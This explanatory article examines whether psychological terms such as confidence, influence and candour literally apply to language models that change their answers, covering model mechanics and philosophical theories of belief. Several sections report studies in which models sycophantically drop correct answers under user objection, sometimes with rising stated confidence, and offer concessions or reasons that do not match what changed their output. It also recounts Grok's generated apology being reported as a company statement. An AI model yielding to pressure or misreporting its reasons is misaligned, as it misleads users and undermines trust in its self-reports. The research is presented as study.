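# Whether human psychological terms such as confidence and influence apply to AI belief updating

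## What happens when a language model changes its answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and generates more text, one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Users and many researchers describe what the models do in words made for human minds, saying that a model is confident or unsure, that a user persuaded it, or that it admitted a mistake. Such language appears in technical work too. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), for example, reports how often a model shows a "change of mind" after advice, and examines whether the model gives opposing advice too much weight. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such descriptions can be true of a program in the way they are true of a person.

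Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model correctly answers Canberra. The user objects that it is Sydney. The model replies that the user is right and that it is now less sure. This text alone does not establish that the model's confidence fell, that the user influenced it, or that it was candid about why it changed its answer, though a reader might conclude all three. Judging these conclusions requires knowing what the model did between the objection and the reply.

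### From text to an answer

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a language model processes text before turning to the philosophy. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token is about 3.5 English characters for its model Claude. Each token has an identifying number, which the model's first layer replaces with a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position in space. Tokens that appear in similar contexts get nearby positions. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, in a design called a transformer. Each block recomputes the vectors using the other tokens, so the vector for "Australia" can come to reflect that the question is about a capital. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activity. How the blocks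 change them depends on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training has already fixed.

From the output of the last block the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

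Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the logits in the same order, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary contains only three city names, with logits of 5 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. Canberra's probability rises to 98.2 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 66.5 per cent at a temperature of 2. The logits are the same each time, so a token probability depends partly on a setting outside the model. This matters to anyone who uses it as a measure of confidence.

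In the last step, the software picks one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole computation again to get the next one. At a temperature of 1, the toy model would therefore answer Sydney about once in every eight or nine tries even if nobody objected, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the objection had any effect.

Lowering the temperature does not fully remove random variation in a model's answers. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of 0, and according to the programming site Real Python, the company's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers who want to know whether an objection changed an answer have to repeat the trial many times or, if they have access to the model's probabilities, use those instead of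 sampled answers.

### What the objection changes

The model generates its second reply through the same loop as its first. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer normally resends the full conversation at every turn, although a beta feature lets the service hold the text for a few minutes. After the objection, the input consists of the question, the answer "Canberra" and the user's claim about Sydney. The model's earlier answer is now text like the rest. According to the guide, developers may also write earlier assistant turns themselves, and the model would process a "Canberra" typed by a developer just as it processes a genuine answer. A person who changes her mind can usually remember holding the earlier view, whereas the model works from the transcript.

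With this longer input, the same weights produce different internal activity and different logits, which is all that physically needs to happen for the answer to flip. If the toy logits became 3 for Canberra, 4 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne, the probability of Canberra would fall from 86.7 to 26.0 per cent and that of Sydney would rise to 70.5 per cent.

The user's objection both rejects Canberra and names Sydney. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested these separately by asking several openly available models short factual questions and varying the follow-up. Some follow-ups merely asked again or agreed, some called the answer wrong without offering another, and some supplied a correct or incorrect answer, with or without saying the first was wrong. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did, in every combination of full-size model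 and question set that Tran retained. Supplying a plausible wrong answer turned many right answers wrong. Saying only "I think that's wrong" unsettled answers without pushing them in any particular direction. Two of the model families usually copied the supplied words exactly when they corrected themselves. On this evidence, the word "Sydney" probably had more effect in the Canberra exchange than the user's disagreement did.

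The model's reply can also affect its final answer, because each token it generates becomes input for the next. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions, read their first answers from the probabilities of the letters A to D, and then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with the same message: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models wrote a free reply, and Lee then read the letter again. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones, with no clear effect on overall accuracy. When Lee raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, keeping the weights, questions and objection the same, the model abandoned 13.6 per cent and corrected 43.2 per cent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

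Lee's result appears to conflict with Tran's, in which a challenge that didn't supply an answer corrected almost no errors. This may be partly because several of Tran's follow-ups asked for a brief reply, and Lee also found few corrections under that condition. The tasks also differed, since Lee's models chose from four options that included the right answer, while Tran's had to produce it.

Many current systems generate a long stretch of text before the visible reply. In Claude Opus 5.5, this "thinking" is always on, and the interface omits its text by default, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The concession a user reads may therefore be only the end of a longer passage.

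### Change within a conversation and change through training

In pretraining, a program shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a vast body of text. Developers then train the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and use human rankings of its outputs to make outputs like the higher-ranked ones more likely (reinforcement learning from human feedback). These changes to the weights persist from one conversation to the next, but the objection about Sydney does not change the weights. A user who opens a new conversation and asks for the capital of Australia gets the same model as before.

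Training still affects how the model responds to the objection, because it set the weights that turn the longer input into a reply. Tran notes that earlier research traced models' tendency to adopt a user's view partly to human raters who reward agreement.

The line between context and weights is less sharp in the mathematics than in the engineering. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that running a model with some context is equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly altered weights. The core of the argument is short. Let $v$ be the vector that reaches the second half of a transformer block when the context is absent, and $v + \Delta v$ the vector that reaches it when the context is present. That half begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W_1$, and

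$$W_1(v + \Delta v) = (W_1 + \Delta W)\,v \quad\text{where}\quad \Delta W = \frac{(W_1 \Delta v)\,v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

A second small correction, to a constant that the block adds at the end, accounts for the rest. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the blocks of Gemma, a Google model. The altered weights are a way of describing the computation. They are not stored, and they apply only while the context is present. The objection can therefore be described as acting on the model like a small, temporary round of training, as long as this is not taken to mean that the model learned anything it will keep.

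In another account of the same process, which *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates* attributes to Xie and colleagues, the model uses its prompt to update "an internal belief state" in an approximation of Bayesian inference, the mathematical rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Yet another account compares the computation to the step-by-step error reduction of training. These theories were developed to explain how a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, which is not much like a user simply contradicting it. "Belief state" is also a term in a mathematical model, and whether it refers to anything like a human belief needs a separate argument.

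Researchers have two common tools for studying a model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from that activity. Lee trained one on Qwen3-4B's activity from just before its first answer, to help predict which right answers the model would later abandon. Predictions from the probability of the chosen letter alone scored 0.797, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the probe raised the score to 0.841. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the internal activity while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B and had it answer without first writing a reply, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent.

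### What the words mean when people use them of each other

A person who is confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia thinks this is very likely to be true. Her friends expect her to act on this belief as well as sound sure of it, for example by betting on it and not bothering to look it up. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street explain that philosophers normally take a credence to be a real mental state that, together with a person's desires, causes her actions.

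Applied to the model, "less sure" is ambiguous. It could refer to Canberra, the answer the model gave up, or to Sydney, the answer it now gives. A model can abandon Canberra and state just as much confidence in Sydney. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) had users contradict correct answers from models that handle images as well as text, and recorded the confidence each model stated with its second answer. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Luna had an adjusted capitulation rate of 61.3 points, while its average stated confidence rose by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports something similar for measured confidence. Under user pressure, far more answers went from right to wrong than the reverse, and many of the replies with increased confidence were among those that had gone wrong.

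Measurements of a model's confidence also differ depending on the method used. Tran took four readings from the same conversations with the model Qwen2.5-7B. The confidence the model stated in words or figures fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy held steady or improved. The probability it gave to the text of its own answer often rose at the same moments. A probe that Tran had fitted to first answers and did not refit rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. Tran also had the model judge whether its own answer was true. The probability of "true" hardly moved under most follow-ups, but it dropped by 0.85 on average when the user had talked the model out of a right answer and into a wrong one. Tran concludes that these readings cannot all be estimates of a single underlying confidence. That seems right, though one of them could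 still be a fair estimate and the others poor ones. In people, too, stated confidence sometimes differs from the confidence implied by their bets.

Influence between people means that what one person says or does changes what another thinks, wants or does, by way of the other's own judgement or feelings. A dinner guest who agrees with his host only to keep the peace has changed what he says without changing his mind. It is easy to check whether an objection causes a model to change its answer, since one can run the conversation with and without the objection and compare. Whether the objection works through anything like judgement or feelings is much harder to check. Conceding in words is also separate from changing an answer. One of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80 per cent of its full-length replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet it abandoned only 19.7 per cent of its right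 answers. When it had to answer at once, without writing a reply first, it never changed an answer.

A candid person tells the truth about what is on her mind and doesn't hold back the part that matters. She can still be mistaken, since someone who had sincerely come to believe the answer was Sydney could candidly say so. Some developers have a related goal for their models. Keeling and Street quote a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues on the aim that a model be "honest about itself and its internal state". In the Canberra exchange, the model's stated reason for changing its answer is that the user is right. The user is wrong, but whether the model lacked candour depends on whether that reason had anything to do with the change. Perhaps the word "Sydney" in the input made the model more likely to write it, and the polite explanation followed because people who give way in writing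 tend to offer one.

An observer who says that the model lost confidence might mean it literally, as she would of a friend. She might also be using technical shorthand for something she can measure, such as a lower probability for one token, or speaking metaphorically, as people do when they call a car stubborn because it won't start. She could intend any of these three meanings when she says that the user influenced the model or that the model was candid, and she may need a different one for each claim.

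## Literal, technical and metaphorical uses of psychological words

The truth of the statement "the model is confident about Canberra" depends partly on what the speaker means by "confident". We can work out what she means without settling whether models have beliefs. For example, someone who says that a ghost moved the chair means it literally, whether or not ghosts exist. Besides the literal, technical and metaphorical meanings, a fourth is common, in which the speaker treats the model as if it had beliefs because this helps her predict what it will do.

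### Four readings of "the model is confident"

Taken literally, "The model is confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia" means that the model has the same kind of state as a confident friend, one that strongly represents Canberra as the capital. The sentence is false if the model has no such state or only a weak one. It cannot be fully restated in non-mental words, because a description of the model's probabilities and outputs could be accurate even if the model lacked that state.

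In technical use, a psychological word refers to a quantity the speaker has defined. Keeling and Street describe several methods that could supply the definition of "confidence". A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and use the percentage it writes. She can ask it 100 times who directed *Fight Club* and, if it answers David Fincher 95 times, report a confidence of 95 per cent. She can also give it the claim that Fincher directed the film and use the probability of the token "True". Her statement about the model's confidence is then false only if the number is lower than she claims, and she could replace "confidence" with her definition throughout without changing the meaning. But the methods can give different results, so "its confidence fell" may be true under one definition and false under another in the same conversation.

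The as-if reading draws on the work of the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), a paper on metaphors for chatbot interfaces, illustrates their idea with people who predict that a bird will fly away because it knows a cat is coming and is afraid. Someone who calls a model confident in this sense expects it, say, to give the same answer tomorrow and to keep it under a mild objection. If such predictions keep failing, she should drop the description, which is as close as an as-if statement comes to being false. She could in principle replace it with a long list of expected behaviours or the arithmetic of the whole network, but she would lose the convenience that justified using it. Dennett himself goes further, since he would deny any division between genuine and counterfeit psychological attributions, as a reviewer of Carrie Figdor's *Pieces of Mind*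 points out in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

When someone uses a metaphor, both the speaker and the listener know that the sentence is literally false. A user who says that a model "dug its heels in" does not mean that it has heels. The comparison can still be a poor one, for instance if the model gave way at the first objection. A plain paraphrase, such as "it gave the same answer five times", makes the same point less vividly. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* quotes the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn's observation that a metaphor can become so common that people forget it is one and take it literally. Readers may therefore take "confident" as a finding when the author meant it as a figure of speech.

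If researchers discovered that nothing inside the model represents Canberra as the capital, the literal speaker would have to withdraw her statement. The technical speaker could keep hers because the number would be unchanged, and the as-if speaker could keep hers as long as her predictions were correct. The metaphorical speaker could also keep hers because she never claimed that there was such a state.

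### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. Because the researchers' sentences look like descriptions of a model's credences, Keeling and Street presume that they are meant that way unless something suggests otherwise. The researchers also support these sentences with measurements, which suggests that they think there is a fact to measure.

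If researchers can measure what they call "confidence", that counts against reading the word as a metaphor, but it does not show whether they are using it literally or as a technical term. Technical terms can also name measurable quantities. Physicists measure work, defined as force multiplied by distance, although work in that sense has little to do with anyone's job. A researcher who uses "confidence" for the probability of a token can likewise measure that probability.

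Keeling and Street next try to rule out the two most obvious non-literal translations, and much of their argument depends on this step. One translation treats "confidence" as shorthand for token probabilities. This would work if researchers attributed to models only confidence about text, such as confidence that "Fincher" comes after "David". In practice they attribute confidence about the world, including about who directed a film, and the probability that one word follows another is not the probability that someone directed a film. A defender of the technical reading can reply by stipulating that "confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" means the probability of "True" after a prompt containing that claim. The definition then mentions the film only as part of a prompt.

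That answer leads to the other translation, on which researchers elicit a useful number and take no view on whether it reflects a credence. An engineer worried about misinformation might train a model to attach probabilities to its claims so that about 80 per cent of the claims marked "80 per cent" are true. A reader deciding how far to trust each claim can use these figures wherever they come from. Keeling and Street reply by pointing to what researchers say they want. Kadavath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they hoped eventually to train honest systems, and that such systems must faithfully evaluate "their level of confidence in their own knowledge and reasoning". Stephanie Lin and colleagues warned in the same year that a model could achieve good calibration by imitating a calibrated person, which they considered a kind of dishonesty. An engineer who wanted only useful numbers would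 have no reason to object to imitation, so researchers who worry about it seem to think that a model could have real confidence.

This is good evidence of what those researchers meant when they wrote about honesty, but weaker evidence about the field in general. Keeling and Street cite the same papers by Kadavath and by Lin as examples of the engineering use, so one team can apparently have both purposes in one paper. The introduction might be about how a model actually judges its own knowledge, while "confidence" in the results refers to a set of numbers. Some of the other wording Keeling and Street quote sounds technical from the start. Lampinen and colleagues wrote that the probabilities of the top answers "can be interpreted as a kind of confidence measure". Ye and colleagues wanted benchmarks to measure uncertainty because two equally accurate models may differ in how uncertain they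 are, and a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread would be enough for that purpose.

The elimination also omits the as-if reading. Keeling and Street allow that some researchers may sometimes intend a non-literal meaning, and the exceptions may be more common than their "in general" suggests. Readers have to judge each paper, and sometimes each sentence, by asking what the author would withdraw if models turned out to have no credences. The literal claims would then all be false, however careful the measurements behind them. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they doubt that current methods would measure them reliably.

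### McDermott's warning about names

Researchers can also move from a technical meaning to a literal one without noticing. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A name like this reminds programmers what a piece of code is for, but it does not change how the code runs, so calling a part "UNDERSTAND" does not make it understand anything. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" and thought they were most likely to mislead the programmer. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes at length his advice to call the main loop "G0034" instead, and then see whether one could convince anybody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

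Training sets a language model's weights, so no programmer writes a part of the model and names it "CONFIDENCE". The wishful name comes in later, when a researcher labels a measurement. Tran's four measurements of Qwen2.5-7B often moved in different directions during the same conversations. If they had neutral names such as G1 to G4, as McDermott advised, nobody would have expected them to move together. Calling all four "confidence" makes their disagreement look like a puzzle about the model's mind, when it may only be a result of giving four quantities one name.

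Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends the complaint to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it tests, and a high score then leads to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". A reading benchmark can still cover much less than the full skill of reading, even though models have improved a great deal since 2021.

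In 1997 Phil Agre, a former AI researcher, described how the habit persists without anyone intending to deceive. In his account, which *wishful mnemonics* also quotes, the practical purpose of AI was to build systems whose workings people could narrate in words like "reasoning", "planning" and "choosing". Researchers gave each word a formal definition and treated its real meaning as an annoying irrelevance. He thought the resulting vagueness made their methods seem more widely applicable than they were. In terms of the four readings, researchers benefited when audiences took their technically defined words literally.

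McDermott still allowed researchers to use psychological words if they could justify them, for example by showing that the program G0034 does some of what understanding does.

### Figdor's case for literal use outside humans

The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that psychological verbs are already acquiring a literal use beyond people. Biologists write in peer-reviewed journals that fruit flies and plants make decisions, that neurons have preferences and that bacteria converse. *1. The Problem*, the first of Figdor's four blog posts on the book, defends what she calls Literalism, the view that such verbs refer to the same capacities in these cases as in humans. She compares the change to the effect of the periodic table on words for physical substances, when objective criteria replaced familiar appearances. *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* explains that Literalism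 is a claim about what the verbs mean, so it may still turn out that only humans have psychological capacities, in which case the biologists' sentences are literal but false.

Her main evidence comes from mathematical models that scientists built for people and then applied elsewhere. In *2. The Evidence* she uses Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model of simple choices between two options, such as whether a picture matches a sample. The model treats a decision as a random walk. A running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate $v$ towards the correct option, with random noise of size $s$ along the way. The decision comes when the total reaches $+a$, for the correct option, or $-a$, for the wrong one. In the simplest version of the model,

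$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right).$$

If $a$, $v$ and $s$ are all 1, the decision is correct 88.1 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Doubling the threshold $a$ raises accuracy to 98.2 per cent but increases the average time to 1.93 units. If the choice is harder, with $v$ at 0.5 and $a$ still at 1, accuracy drops to 73.1 per cent and the average time is 0.92 units.

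DasGupta and colleagues applied the model to fruit flies in 2014. They trained the flies to choose the stronger of two odours and then varied the difference in strength. As the model predicts, smaller differences meant slower drift and more mistakes. Flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP took longer than normal flies to reach similar accuracy.

Figdor uses results like these to build an argument modelled on a familiar one for the existence of other people's minds. In this argument, I make my own choices through decision-making, and a single quantitative model fits my choices and those of others, including flies. Either the model describes the same process in all of us, or it describes something else in everyone but me. The first possibility explains all the cases at once, so the others probably make decisions too. Figdor adds that scientists cannot make data from a new species fit a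 model just because they want it to, so a good fit is evidence regardless of how much a fly resembles a person.

Figdor rejects the view, which she attributes to Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker, that applying psychological words to non-humans is nonsense. She also rejects the view that these uses are metaphorical, arguing that it assumes what it needs to prove, namely that the words' meanings already exclude non-humans. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she takes more seriously the view that "decide" refers to a full capacity in people but to mere behaviour, or a thinner capacity, in flies. She asks its defenders for a principled way to make that distinction without simply treating humans as the standard.

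In *Why I am not a Literalist*, Zoe Drayson (2020) disputes Figdor's evidence. She observes that equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of cars, yet nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. The formulas above could similarly fit different kinds of process, since they contain a drift, a noise level and a threshold but nothing specific to deciding. Drayson adds that the drift-diffusion model is not even evidence that people make decisions, because its inventors assumed they do when they built it. Other models of human decision-making include steps such as defining a goal, retrieving options from long-term memory and picking a strategy. Scientists have not managed to apply these models to flies, which Drayson counts as evidence against Figdor's conclusion. Her objection seems right about any single equation, but Figdor's case would be much stronger if several models of one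 human capacity, including some that describe its internal steps, all fit the same nonhuman system.

In her review of *Pieces of Mind*, Joulia Smortchkova argues that the mathematical model was already an abstraction when psychologists applied it to people, so the concept they later extended to flies may not have been literal. Similarly, a psychologist who represents human confidence as a number from 0 to 1 leaves out much of what people mean when they call a friend confident. If the same mathematics fitted people and language models, this might show only that one technical term applies to both.

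Figdor's four options may also be too few. The *Notre Dame* reviewer notes that a non-human capacity could be real and differ in kind from the human one without being a lesser version of it. If this were true of language models, "confident" would describe an actual state of the model that is related to human confidence but not the same.

Figdor limited the book to living things, but wrote that this restriction rests on present evidence and may be temporary given advances in artificial intelligence. When a reader raised the case of memristors, a type of electronic component, she replied that she had not claimed that they have mental states. Her argument, if it works, therefore shows only that the meaning of "confident" allows a language model to be literally confident, not that any model is. Drayson largely agrees that the meaning allows this, and even thinks the point is not new. Functionalism,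 a long-established theory that identifies mental states by what they do, already allows Martians and whole nations to have them.

### The dispute over anthropomorphic wording

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines anthropomorphism as attributing human-like properties to non-human entities. Under this definition, an anthropomorphic statement can be true. Much of the recent criticism concerns how such wording affects the people who write and read it.

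One complaint about anthropomorphic wording is that it narrows research. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common the wording is using AnthroScore, which hides a system's name in a sentence and has a small language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if a human pronoun fit better in at least one sentence. Among more than 200,000 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 to 40 per cent, and among those that mention large language models it reached 48 per cent. The wording is becoming more common, but AnthroScore does not show whether an author meant "confident" literally or as the name of a number.

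To show that the style does harm, Ibrahim and Cheng point to less human-like methods that have worked well. Models can process raw bytes instead of pieces of words, and can carry intermediate results forward as vectors instead of writing out their reasoning in English. These methods show that copying people is not always best. They are weaker evidence that the vocabulary held anyone back, because researchers developed both while it was spreading. Ibrahim and Cheng also accept that human analogies have often been productive, and credit them with helping to inspire step-by-step prompting and the attention mechanism in transformers.

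Another complaint is that the wording shifts responsibility away from developers. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to laws that speak of AI making a decision, because this blurs the difference between a system that produces an output and the people who choose to rely on it. Brookings recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for AI, keep "decide" for people and institutions, and name the contractor who runs a face-matching program instead of stating that "AI verifies identity". It acknowledges that "agent", "learning" and "memory" began as legitimate technical terms, but thinks the trouble starts when policymakers and marketers use them as if they described something human.

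In January 2026, Newsweek reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating a sexualised image of young girls, and CNBC reported that Grok was fixing lapses in its safeguards. According to *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026), xAI had made no such statement. Reuters had asked the company for comment and received a stock three-word reply. Reuters journalists then found and reported a post from Grok's account that expressed deep regret and promised a review by xAI. Grok had generated the post after a user prompted it to write a "heartfelt apology". The press had accepted generated text in place of an answer from the company. Vocabulary was probably only part of the cause of this mistake, since Ball notes that the post came from an official-looking account and took the form reporters expected.

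This is a good reason for news reports and laws to name the people responsible, but it is irrelevant to whether psychological words are literally true of models. Employers are responsible for much of what their staff do at work, even though their staff have beliefs and make decisions. Similarly, if models turned out to have beliefs, that alone would not excuse the companies that build and sell them.

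Avoiding psychological words also creates problems. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a January 2026 post on a statistics blog, Jessica imagines a speaker who mentions the "beliefs" of language models and meets an objection from the audience. The speaker tries "subjective distributions", "belief-like representation", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability representations", but somebody objects to each, and further objections take up the rest of the talk. The speaker's best reply is that human beliefs are hard to identify too. The beliefs that researchers record depend on how they ask, people's stated probabilities often break the rules of probability, and people's reported beliefs do not always explain their choices.

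The reply works against anyone who rejects talk of model beliefs only because the measurements are imperfect, since the same standard would rule out much of psychology. It gives no reason to think that models have beliefs. With people, we have other grounds for thinking there is something to measure, and an audience member in the post makes this point by insisting that people can believe things. Jessica wrote in the comments that she wasn't recommending casual use of the word. Her speaker was using the conventional decision-theory term for a probability distribution, and she had never seen anyone object to it when the subject was an idealised rational agent.

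Readers of the post disagreed about whether a warning would help. One thought caveats were tedious among people who know the technical sense, and another doubted that such audiences understand the terms. A third said that "belief" invites the public to think of a model as a person. Someone else proposed opening with a notice that the terms come from methods for studying human behaviour, and that language models don't have beliefs "in the same sense as humans do". That notice takes a side, because people who use the terms literally think that models do have beliefs in that sense. A neutral speaker could say which quantity she had measured and leave open whether it reflects a belief.

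## What a system needs in order to have beliefs

Saying literally that a model is confident about Canberra credits it with a strong belief. Whether that is correct depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether models partly process representations, as animals do, or only memorise text and look up continuations in something like a table. The answer matters a great deal to whether a model has beliefs on some theories, while others give more weight to what the model does than to how it does it.

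### Three theories and one changed answer

On representational theories, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a belief is an inner state that represents something as true and plays the right part in producing what its holder says and does. Probably most philosophers of mind accept some version of this, according to a survey by Eric Schwitzgebel that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes. To believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model would need an internal state that is about the city and its status. A state that merely made the word "Canberra" more likely after the word "capital" would not be enough. Good evidence would be a pattern of activity that appears whenever the subject comes up, in English or in French, and that feeds into related answers, such as where the Australian parliament sits. If researchers altered the pattern and all these answers changed together, that would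 support the claim that the model has the belief, while a change in only the one word would count against it. On this view, a model could say Sydney after a user objects and still believe Canberra, since the inner state might survive the objection.

Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true. A person who believes that Canberra is the capital gives that answer however the question is worded, corrects a friend who says Sydney, and books a flight to Canberra if she wants to see parliament. A model that did the equivalent in many settings would fit this profile. It would fit badly if a small change of wording altered its answer, or if it reversed its answer whenever a user contradicted it. In Lee's experiment, Qwen3-4B gave up some of its right answers when challenged without evidence but kept the large majority. People sometimes give way to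 such challenges too. Dispositionalists don't require a perfect record, so results like Lee's are better evidence of how closely a model fits the profile than of whether it has a belief at all.

Interpretivism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if crediting it with them is the best way to predict and explain its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. If interpretivism is right, someone who calls a model confident only because the description helps her predict its behaviour may be saying something literally true without meaning to.

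An interpretivist cannot attribute beliefs one at a time. Robert Stalnaker defined believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief, along with one's other beliefs, were true. The belief that explains an action therefore depends on the desire one pairs it with. When the model switches to Sydney, one observer might conclude that it now believes Sydney is the capital and wants to answer correctly, and another that it still believes the capital is Canberra and wants to please the user. Both descriptions fit the reply, but they lead to different predictions if, say, the same user then asked the model to plan a visit to parliament without mentioning a city. If neither description predicted better than a simple rule, such as "it repeats the last city the user named", an interpretivist would have no reason to credit the model with either belief.

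*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests something close to this by assessing whether one underlying belief state could explain a model's different outputs. Early models were not coherent enough for this description to be clearly useful, but it predicted the behaviour of highly capable models well. The paper adds that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that models have beliefs. A representationalist could take that position, but an interpretivist would find it hard to defend, because successful prediction is most of what she means by belief. Interpretivism may be too permissive, however, and *AI Wellbeing* points out that some versions of it might credit even thermometers with beliefs and desires. Interpretivists can reply that attributing beliefs to a thermometer doesn't improve on the predictions we can make from its physics, whereas nobody can predict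 a chatbot's answers by working through billions of weights by hand.

### Goldstein and Levinstein on representation

Nearly every theory of belief requires some mixture of inner representations and dispositions to act, so Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine the two separately in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They ask whether patterns of activity inside models meet the conditions that different philosophers have set for representation, and they think the evidence that models represent the world is strong.

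Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules. It still learned to produce mostly legal moves. Li's team trained probes to read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The internal activity therefore meets the condition that a representation must carry information about what it represents, much as smoke carries information about fire.

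A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe extracts. The activity might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from them. Li's team therefore edited the activity so that the probe's output showed a square had changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, which is good evidence that the pattern helps to cause the output. Fodor had required any genuine representation to have this kind of causal role.

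Fodor also required representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. On this requirement, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a test that left out all the training games beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. The model did equally well on those games, so it could not have just memorised them. In another study, a network learning addition that wraps around like hours on a clock first memorised examples, then developed a general method, and then lost the memorised answers.

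Other philosophers hold that a representation must share the structure of what it represents, as a map does. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the positions of cities and landmarks from the activity of Llama-2, an open model trained on text, and that the results closely matched real geography. This is closer to the Canberra case than a board game is, although knowing where a city is differs from believing that it is a capital. According to a further group of theories, what a state represents depends on how it arose. A toad's visual state represents small, dark, moving things because natural selection kept it, since toads that responded to such things caught more flies. Training similarly keeps whatever reduces a model's errors. It adjusts weights towards fewer errors, whereas evolution relies on random mutation, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why that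 difference should matter to these theories.

They also report contrary evidence. Later analysis of Othello-GPT suggests that it may choose moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Some models that have learned "A is B" fail when asked about B. This casts doubt on whether they have beliefs, because we would hesitate to say that a person believed Canberra was the capital of Australia if she could not name Australia's capital. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may exist but depend heavily on context.

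Even a good representation need not be a belief. A person who hopes for rain tomorrow represents it without necessarily believing it will come. Keeling and Street make the same point about probes that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Such a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have proposed four criteria for distinguishing belief-like representations from other kinds, and they regard the evidence so far as inconclusive.

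### Dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have stable dispositions to act. One worry is that a model only produces text. They answer that a person who did nothing but exchange messages could still have beliefs and desires, and that some models do control physical equipment. Google's PaLM-E, for example, could direct a robot arm to find and pick up a bag of crisps.

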